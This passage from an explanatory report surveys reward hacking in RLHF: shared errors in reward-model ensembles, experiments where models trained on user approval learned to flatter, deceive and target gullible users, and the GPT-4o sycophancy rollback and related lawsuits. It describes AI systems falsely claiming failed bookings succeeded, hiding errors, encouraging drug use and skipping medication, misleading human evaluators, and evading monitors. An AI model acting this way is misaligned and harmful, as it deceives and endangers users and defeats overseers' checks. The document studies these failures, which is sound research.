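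The lists are the most relevant of these to chatbots. The raters' preferences don't obviously explain them, since lists were equally common among the replies that raters preferred and those they rejected. The reward models must have come to favor lists because of something else they had in common, such as their architecture or the kind of text they were trained on. A whole ensemble can therefore share an error even when the raters have no such bias.

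Eisenstein and colleagues base their explanation on distance from the training data. When replies resemble those in the data, ensemble members with different seeds disagree about borderline cases, which is a useful warning. On very different replies, all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If they do, a variance penalty is small for the replies that most need one.

However, when the policy trained on each of the five members individually, it produced about 50% lists with only three of them, and the ensemble in this test used the mean. The other two might have held the policy back under a more cautious rule. By contrast, both the lengthening and the shortening of summaries appeared with every member.

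### Cheaper ensembles

Storing ten separate reward models of about two billion parameters each takes roughly 90 gigabytes, according to *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025). The paper's compact alternative takes 9.34 gigabytes, about as much as one of the ten. It has a single encoder, the large part of the network that turns a conversation into a list of numbers, and ten "heads" that each turn the list into a score. Each head has 2,048 trainable weights. If the encoder doesn't represent some feature of a reply, such as whether a stated fact is true, no head's score can reflect it.

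Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, trained the encoder along with three heads and used the lowest of the three scores. With a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and a gold model about five times larger, the policy reached a gold score similar to that of a policy trained with three separate models. The shared version needed one pass through the reward data instead of three. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that more than about three heads may add noise rather than useful diversity. The result is encouraging for small ensembles, but the three separate models also shared their pretraining, so it doesn't show that heads can replace separately pretrained models.

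Low-rank adapters are a compromise between full copies of the network and separate heads. They replace a large matrix $W$ of the network with $W + BA$, where $W$ is fixed and the two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ are different for each member. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, adapters of rank 8 add about 33,000 weights per member, compared with 4.2 million for a full copy. Each member can change how the network processes a reply at every layer that has an adapter, not just how the last layer scores the result. In its review of earlier work, *UMM-RM* (2025) reports a comparison in which ensembles of adapters resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

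The design that needs the least compute at run time averages the members' weights into a single reward model, as developers also do with policies. *UMM-RM* cites work in which this improved reliability on unfamiliar replies. When the members differ only slightly, the merged model's score is close to the mean of their scores, so in the worked example it would probably pick the exploit. Merging also discards the disagreement between members, so developers can't use the minimum or the variance penalty.

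| Design | Work for each scored reply | Minimum or variance penalty possible | Separate pretraining possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | One full pass per member | Yes | Yes |
| Shared encoder, several heads | One full pass | Yes | No |
| Low-rank adapters | One pass per member, one stored base model | Yes | No |
| Averaged weights | One full pass | No | No |

The last column shows a less obvious drawback of the designs that use fewer computing resources. Each starts from one pretrained model, so it lacks the kind of diversity that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

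### Whether more judges still help in 2026

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy reward is close enough to the true reward on average, the gains from training on it carry over to the true reward, and uses this to explain why averaging reward models helps. But an error that all the models share limits how close their average can get to the true reward.

Developers now often use general language models as judges in place of purpose-built reward models. Because different companies pretrain these models on different data, one might hope their errors are more independent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a direct test of such a judge on school mathematics problems. An evaluator model reads the policy's solution and is asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward increases with the probability it assigns to "Yes". With the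 policy as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the scores of four evaluators from four different developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy found empty formulas that most of the evaluators rated highly. Giving the evaluator the correct answers to some of the training problems worked much better than adding three evaluators. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had answers to 10% of the problems, and even 1% was enough to prevent the collapse, with a slight loss of accuracy.

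Models also share errors when they answer questions themselves. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the loss from shared errors as an effective number of judges. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance and average correlation $\rho$, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

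$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In their measurements, four judges were worth about 1.5. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better. Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that random mistakes by that judge look like errors shared by the whole panel.

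They also prove that the judges' scores alone aren't enough to detect a shared error. If we raise the assumed true quality of a reply and lower the assumed shared error by the same amount, every judge's score stays the same, and so does every disagreement between judges. The flattering reply's scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 could come from a reply worth 0.93 and judges with no shared error, or from a reply worth 0.3 that all of them overrate by 0.63. Telling the two cases apart requires information from outside the panel.

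Ensembles still gave a modest benefit in the main practical test. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one solution was correct for about 44 problems. The best single judge picked a correct solution for 9 problems. Selecting by the mean of five judges' scores gave a correct solution for 12, and selecting by the minimum gave 13. These counts are too small to rank the rules, and no rule reliably beat the mean. Across all possible panels, five judges chose correct solutions 2.8 percentage points more often than one judge, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8 points. Panels of five also overrated their chosen solutions much less than single judges did.

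Mathematics problems have answers that can serve as the outside information. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) also uses problems with known true rewards to set the weights in a pool of models. Conversation mostly lacks such answers. Afrin and Shihab tried two learned judges from different model families as outside standards. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so a developer who used one judge to find the panel's shared errors in open-ended conversation might reach the opposite conclusion with the other.

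More human comparisons are an alternative to more judges, but their returns diminish quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons at a KL distance of at most $K$:

$$\text{gain} \le s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of true scores among possible replies and $p$ the share of those replies that could answer a given prompt. When data is the limiting factor, raising $pM$ from a thousand to a million raises the limit by only about 38%. The square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted their experiments closely, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion.

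The limit holds for any method of turning the comparisons into a policy, so in their model it also applies to an ensemble whose members all learned from the same comparisons. The model assumes that each reply's quality is independent of every other's. Real reward models can do better than the limit by generalising from one reply to similar ones, but this also leads them to share errors.

Errors that ensemble members share matter more in long conversations. Eisenstein's dialogue task scores one next turn at a time and doesn't include the user's reaction to it. Suppose a chatbot instead maximises an ensemble's mean score, summed over $T$ turns. On each turn, the $N$ members share an error $b$, and each also has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shared error adds up to $Tb$, while the typical size of the combined independent errors grows only to $\sigma\sqrt{T/N}$. With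 five members, $\sigma = 0.5$ and a shared error of 0.1 in favour of flattery, the independent errors are larger on a single turn, at 0.22 against 0.1. Over twenty turns, they come to 1.0 and the shared error comes to 2.0.

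## Training on simulated users' approval

A reward can also be wrong for only some users. Most people may give a thumbs-up to sound advice, while a few give it to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. A chatbot trained on both groups' clicks could learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already been through safety training, on the approval of simulated users. The experiment used a single policy rather than an ensemble, so it isolates the effect of the reward.

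The team call a user "gameable" if a chatbot can get that user's approval by harmful means.

### From ratings to thumbs

A company that collects thumbs has single replies marked good or bad, while the usual training of reward models needs pairs of replies to the same message. The team therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single marked replies by making the approved ones more likely and the others less likely. Each round of training has four steps:

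1. The current model holds conversations that start from new situations, which another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The program ignores the rest.
4. KTO updates the model on these examples, and the updated model starts the next round.

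So ten of every 160 conversations become good examples and ten become bad ones. The rating in step 2 is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulator gives each one. If it gives a 50% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 3, the reward is 6.5. The team ranked conversations this way because the simulators were very bad at giving a thumbs-up or thumbs-down only occasionally when asked directly.

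Training continued until the average rating levelled off. The team then examined the highest-rated version, since a developer would presumably release that one.

The model can discover manipulation only through random variation in its own replies, since it is never instructed to manipulate users. But *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, points out that optimising human feedback rewards any means of getting it, including tricks. A variant that learns only from the best conversations gave similar results, though it converged more slowly and less reliably.

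### Therapy, bookings, risks and politics

The experiments used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting situations in all.

| Setting | Topics | Turns | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | 12, such as gambling, smoking and theft | 1 | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Failed bookings | Flights, hotels, restaurants, events | 2 | Not hearing about errors | To claim success, change the user's mind or carry on as if nothing had failed |
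| Advice on risky actions | 8, such as drinking and skipping medication | 2 | Feeling good, as the user does after taking the risk | To leave out the dangers and nudge the user towards the risk |
| Political questions | 4 political leanings | 1 | Agreement | To agree with any view, however extreme |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some conversations about risky actions, though it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared in all four settings within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. GPT-4o-mini, another language model, judged most of the conversations. For risky actions, the measure was how often the simulated user took the action.

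In one example, a chef who had survived an overdose wondered whether to take heroin before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called a small hit a great idea. In another, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of an anti-rejection drug would hardly matter. When a restaurant's reservation system was down, it claimed to have booked the table.

The booking assistant's standing instructions included a note that users can't see error messages and won't know about an error unless the assistant mentions it, which is close to a hint that it could hide errors. But the untrained model had the same instructions, and in the paper's example it told the user about a technical problem.

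### When two users in a hundred are gameable

In the runs above, every user was gameable. That assumption is reasonable for bookings, because nobody sees the failed attempt, but much less reasonable for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. The team therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy-like setting.

Each conversation opened with a profile of the user's job, history and character, like one a chatbot's memory function might keep. Gameable users had traits suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users had traits suggesting independence. The simulator's instructions matched these traits. In conversations about overspending, gameable users wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, and the others wanted it to advise against overspending.

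When only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave appropriate advice to the rest. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the team's summary for the forum LessWrong, adds that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on how many there were.

To illustrate the difference, the team gave one trained model the same message from a man called Mateo, about losing his temper with his staff and his wife, with two profiles that differed only in his character traits. When the profile described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to explore its causes. When it described him as gullible, the model blamed his staff and family and said his wife needed to be more submissive.

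Maximising the average rating leads to exactly this policy. Suppose, with invented ratings, that gameable users give 9 to harmful encouragement and 3 to sound advice, and that other users give 2 and 8:

| Policy | Gameable users (2%) | Other users (98%) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 3 | 8 | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 9 | 2 | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 9 | 8 | 8.02 |

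If the model had to treat all users alike, the majority's ratings would keep it from giving harmful replies. Once it can tell the groups apart, it can please each one separately, so the highest-rated policy gives gameable users the replies it would give if all users were gameable. Suppose these users make up a share $p$ of the total and rate harmful replies $H$ and sound replies $h$, with $H > h$. Giving harmful replies only to them then raises the average rating by $p(H-h)$ compared with giving everyone sound advice, and this gain is positive however small $p$ is.

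A gain of 0.12 points may be enough to learn from because only the highest- and lowest-rated conversations get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If the program ranks all the conversations together, as in the paper's pseudocode, those in which gameable users receive unwelcome advice fall into the worst-rated sixteenth. Gameable users are 2% of all users, but they could then supply almost a third of the thumbs-down examples. The team also argues in its summary that the number of examples matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training text. Similarly, a service with a million rated conversations would have 20,000 from a 2% minority.

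The model also has to recognise gameable users. The team tested this with several variants, in all of which half of the users were gameable:

- **Clear first message, no profile:** the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than with profiles.
- **Subtle first message, no profile:** it struggled to separate the groups in one turn but managed in two.
- **Identical first messages:** it could only find out from the user's answer, and it often got this wrong. Conversations were harmful for 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.
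- **Favourite colour:** gameable users liked red and the others blue. The model again learned faster than with traits about gullibility, perhaps because the word "gullible" had at first made it more careful.

Targeting gameable users is easier in these variants than it looks. With the invented ratings, a harmful reply gains 6 points from a gameable user and loses 6 from anyone else, so it raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When half of users are gameable, the slightest evidence is enough, but when only 2% are, a cue would have to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the others. A note that someone treats the chatbot's word as absolute truth may well meet that threshold, but a hint in a first message might not. Williams and colleagues say that the proportions in the third variant would probably change with the share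 of gameable users. Their results show targeting when gameable users are a small minority and when cues are faint, but not when both are true at once.

### Why average test scores hardly moved

The team ran the trained models on two published tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first gives quiz questions with and without the user's own guess and measures how far the guess changes the accuracy of the answers. The second asks for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and measures whether its tone depends on what the user says about the work. The third has the model complete sentences and counts how often at least one of 25 completions is toxic. The scores appear in the conference version of the paper, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), and higher ones are worse:

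| Model | Sycophantic answers | Sycophantic feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Failed bookings | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

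The model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original. Its harmful behaviour depends on a user profile, which quiz questions don't include. The team compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular cue, except that nobody planted this one. Adding profiles in realistic proportions wouldn't help much. If the model gave harmful replies to 90% of gameable users and nobody else, a 2% share of such users would raise the average rate of harm by only 1.8 percentage points, so a test has to report results for these users separately.

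Targeting can't be the whole explanation, though. The booking model deceived users in general, yet its scores match the original's to two decimal places, because these tests don't cover false claims about bookings. The model that nudged users towards risky actions improved on all three tests. But the learned behaviour carried over to new topics within each setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained on risky actions also made false claims about bookings.

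A reader of the LessWrong summary suggested running the tests with each user's stored memory included. One of the researchers replied that this would take few enough resources to do regularly and would probably catch some, but not all, of the harmful behaviour.

Reading the model's reasoning was no more reliable. The team took a model trained with 10% gameable users and had it write out its motives before each reply. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the profile said that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. When he asked whether he should take it, only one of twenty replies advised against it. The written reasoning for another reply was that the doctors were wrong. The team acknowledge that such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, so it is poor evidence of an intention to deceive.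 But a monitor who trusted the stated motives would have missed the problem.

### Safety data and a filtering judge

One obvious remedy is to keep training the model to be harmless, so in every round the team mixed in examples from two public collections of human judgements about safe and unsafe replies. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harm fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in the therapy-like one. But the test scores improved a lot, with the score for sycophantic answers falling from 0.14 to 0.06. A developer who relied on those scores would conclude that the safety data had worked.

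A likely reason is that the two kinds of data don't conflict. The public examples lack the profiles included in the therapy conversations, so the model can learn to be harmless in one context and seek approval in the other, just as it learned to distinguish the two kinds of user.

The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried giving the judge a short instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm with a strict limit. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their advantages didn't work.

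The filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One user wanted a pass for a film festival and worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the search for tickets failed, the filtered model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a shorter film or a trailer first. This spares the user bad news, and they might never find out that anything went wrong, whereas a user with a false booking would find out on arrival.

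This happened even though the judge could see the error message and had explicit instructions to count hiding errors as deception. Like the minimum rule for reward models, the filter fails on replies that both the user and the judge overrate. Most versions of the filter are also weaker than the minimum rule, because they discard a rejected conversation without penalizing the model.

The therapy and political settings failed for a different reason. There the judge did remove most of the bad conversations, and what remained was borderline at worst, but the model still became harmful. The team's explanation is that, among the remaining replies, slightly worse ones got better ratings than slightly better ones, and the model extrapolated from that difference. If this is right, removing every harmful example isn't enough. Developers would also have to make sure that slightly more harmful replies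 don't get higher ratings, which is much harder to check.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and problematic behaviour again rose significantly. They regard these results as a lower bound because they tuned the settings less carefully for these models. The effect is therefore not limited to one model, though all of these are small compared with the largest commercial ones.

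The simulated users are the weaker part of the experiment. A language model gave the approval, following instructions that specified what each kind of user wanted. The team therefore assumed that gameable users reward harmful encouragement, rather than showing it. The booking tool always failed, and users who took a risk always enjoyed it. The team admit that this is unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, not to estimate how common it is.

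Their better reply is the 2% experiment. If the model finds even a small minority of users it can game, the simulation needs to be right about only a few people. They argue that some real users would approve of harmful replies because people like to have their opinions confirmed, rate a reply before its consequences arrive, and can't see everything the chatbot does. These reasons are plausible, but the argument also depends on real clicks being consistent enough to learn from and on the minority being recognisable, and the simulation had both features built in. The team note that the reported conversations with Chai's Eliza resemble their model's, which is suggestive but doesn't show what caused the Eliza conversations.

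The conversations were also very short. In exploratory runs with up to ten turns, training was so unstable that harm did not increase significantly beyond what one or two turns produced. The team attribute this to their method and expect better ones to make manipulation more effective. The experiment can't confirm that an advantage for flattery builds up over a long conversation.

### Wrong answers that people approve

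Trying this on real people would mean deploying a possibly harmful chatbot to vulnerable users again and again, which the team rejected as costly and ethically doubtful. They point instead to a study in which people judged less sensitive material. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training a policy against a reward model.)

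In one task, a model with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from different models. In the other task, a model wrote a program and earned a reward if the program passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

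Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements. The correct answers were known, so Wen and colleagues could compare approval with correctness before and after training:

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
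|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up wrong more than half the time. The last row covers only tasks the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in task difficulty can't explain the change.

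The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's output. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model was correct more often and misled people far less often when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

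Detection was difficult here too. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on their model's internal activity, but it did little better than chance. The same method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when given a certain cue.

Williams and colleagues argue that these results probably understate what would happen with real users. A model usually knows nothing about the paid evaluator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general, whereas users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. This is a sound argument that a model trained on users' approval would have more opportunity to tailor its tricks to individuals. Wen's study supports the claim that training on a proxy for human approval can lead real people to approve of worse answers than they realise. It does not test whether a model would target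 individuals, because its model had no information about individual evaluators.

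## User approval as a training signal in deployed assistants

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. Part of the updated model's reward came from real users' clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, the kind of signal that Williams and colleagues had simulated. OpenAI published two accounts in the following week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* is a short apology. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed on May 2, describes how the company trained and tested the update.

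### Four days in April

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. According to OpenAI, besides praising people, the withdrawn model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

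OpenAI trains such an update in two stages. The model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. Reinforcement learning then combines several rewards, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour), and that users like. The relative weights of these rewards shape how the model behaves.

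OpenAI often tests small changes to training separately and then combines them. In April the changes included more recent data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT stores about a user), and a new reward computed from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each had looked beneficial by itself.

Changes that are harmless individually can do damage together. As an invented example, suppose the existing rewards score a plain answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.08 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the plain answer 0.12 points ahead, so testing each change separately shows no problem. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04 points.

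In an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback likely amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

OpenAI established which changes it made and how its tests came out. To show that the thumbs reward caused the sycophancy, it would have had to train the same update without that reward and compare how sycophantic the two versions were. Neither account reports such a comparison. In the first account, OpenAI is less guarded and blames too much focus on short-term feedback.

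Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) came to a similar conclusion in a later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that teams at OpenAI examined the update and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

They also report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update that staff called GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG already flattered users before OpenAI added the thumbs reward in April, that reward may have made the problem worse but can't have started it.

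### Tests that measured approval again

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions about areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally showed good results. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which does not include flattery. None of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy, although the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model, but some of the expert testers, who chat with a model to judge how it feels, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update.

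The A/B test was a poor way to settle the disagreement. OpenAI says such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks, so a good result on those clicks mainly confirmed that the training had worked.

Average results can also hide harm to a small group, as they did in the experiments of Williams and colleagues. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. (The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused the symptoms.) At that rate, a test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such users, too few to noticeably change the overall approval rate, and some of them might well approve of a chatbot that agreed with their delusions.

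The company promised to change its process so that problems with deception, reliability or personality could block a release even when A/B test results were good. It would add sycophancy evaluations to its checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and send some updates to volunteers first. It would also announce small updates and their known limitations.

In the first account, the company promises to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in the reward. This could help, since an answer that pleases a user today may disappoint them next week. But the reward would still depend on user satisfaction, and if the company measures that by whether people come back, it is measuring retention, as Chai did.

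### Daily users and the decision to release

The two accounts don't describe the usage patterns in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people were more likely to return daily to the new version, which staff called HH, than to the other candidates. By then, how often people came back had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts can be true if remarks in the channel didn't count as test results, but the warning sounds much clearer in the employees' account.

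User approval had also shaped GPT-4o before April 2025. Schechner, Jin and Hagey report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Wall Street Journal, 2025) that an internal shift towards one-click feedback helped make the model sycophantic and significantly raised the number of daily users. A longer version of the report, which Low reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (2025), adds that ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side millions of times a day. OpenAI distilled their choices into a training signal that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

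People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, the comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Some staff had warned that overusing the signal could make the model unsafe. This would explain why GG was already sycophantic. However, the evidence consists of anonymous recollections without figures, and GPT-4o's other attractions, such as handling speech and images, could account for some of the growth in daily users.

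In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Many users found it cold, and the company restored paying subscribers' access to GPT-4o. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked for "better use of user signals" and named the top of LM Arena as an example of where OpenAI should be.

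LM Arena's voters compare single answers, so this was a short-term target. It came seven months after the promise about long-term satisfaction. OpenAI told the Journal that it balances user feedback with expert review and testing, and that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from becoming too powerful. A company can do both and still give user feedback more weight than before.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. Shortly before, Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1% of users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Such users would have given the model excellent ratings, and a developer who looked only at ratings couldn't tell whether the attachment was good for those users.

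### Lawsuits over GPT-4o

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* summarises their claim that ChatGPT encouraged him and validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that his misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to any harm. After the suit was filed, it acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. By late November 2025, it faced five wrongful-death suits.

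Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a roughly 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since discontinued the model. It had not yet responded in court when the article appeared.

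Both cases concern more than the withdrawn update. Adam Raine began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025, before the update existed, and Wan's alleged plan dates from early 2026, long after OpenAI had removed it. A court could therefore find GPT-4o defective without ruling on the thumbs reward of April 2025.

Eight American states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and build dependency. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. Many of the private suits in California are now coordinated in one proceeding, which the Wan case joins.

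The states' claim about motive is stronger than the public evidence. Employees' accounts suggest that OpenAI tracked return visits and released a version that did well on that measure despite doubts about its tone. This is consistent with either carelessness or a plan to make people dependent.

Causation is also hard to prove. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't show how many of the people would have become ill anyway, which OpenAI maintains is still an open question.

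Some cases may end before a court considers what effect the chatbot had. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, November 25, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that established law doesn't recognise such claims.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta published a controlled comparison, which OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a chatbot on "love reactions", the hearts that Meta AI users can add to a reply by pressing and holding it. About one reply in a thousand gets a heart.

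The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts were more closely associated with retention. Among new users, a heart rate ten percentage points higher on the first day corresponded to 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis adjusted for first-day usage, but people who send hearts may have liked the chatbot more to begin with. If the rate is a share of all replies, ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average heart rate, so the result is a poor guide to what a small increase in hearts would do.

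The reward model was a language model with eight billion parameters. It learned to predict whether the user would add a heart to a reply, given the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. The team trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that it had enough of them to learn from. Every reply without a heart counted as a negative example, although most users who don't add a heart probably just don't bother to.

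Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, the reward model scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped with the refusals, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to preserve justified ones.

The chatbot itself had 70 billion parameters. It trained on three rewards, each with its own set of prompts: the heart model, a helpfulness model and a safety model. The last two had learned from comparisons by annotators. In each step the program generated four replies to a prompt and used the best one to update the chatbot, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The team fixed the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight for hearts. They then tested three versions on live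 users, with at least a million prompts each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unjustified refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

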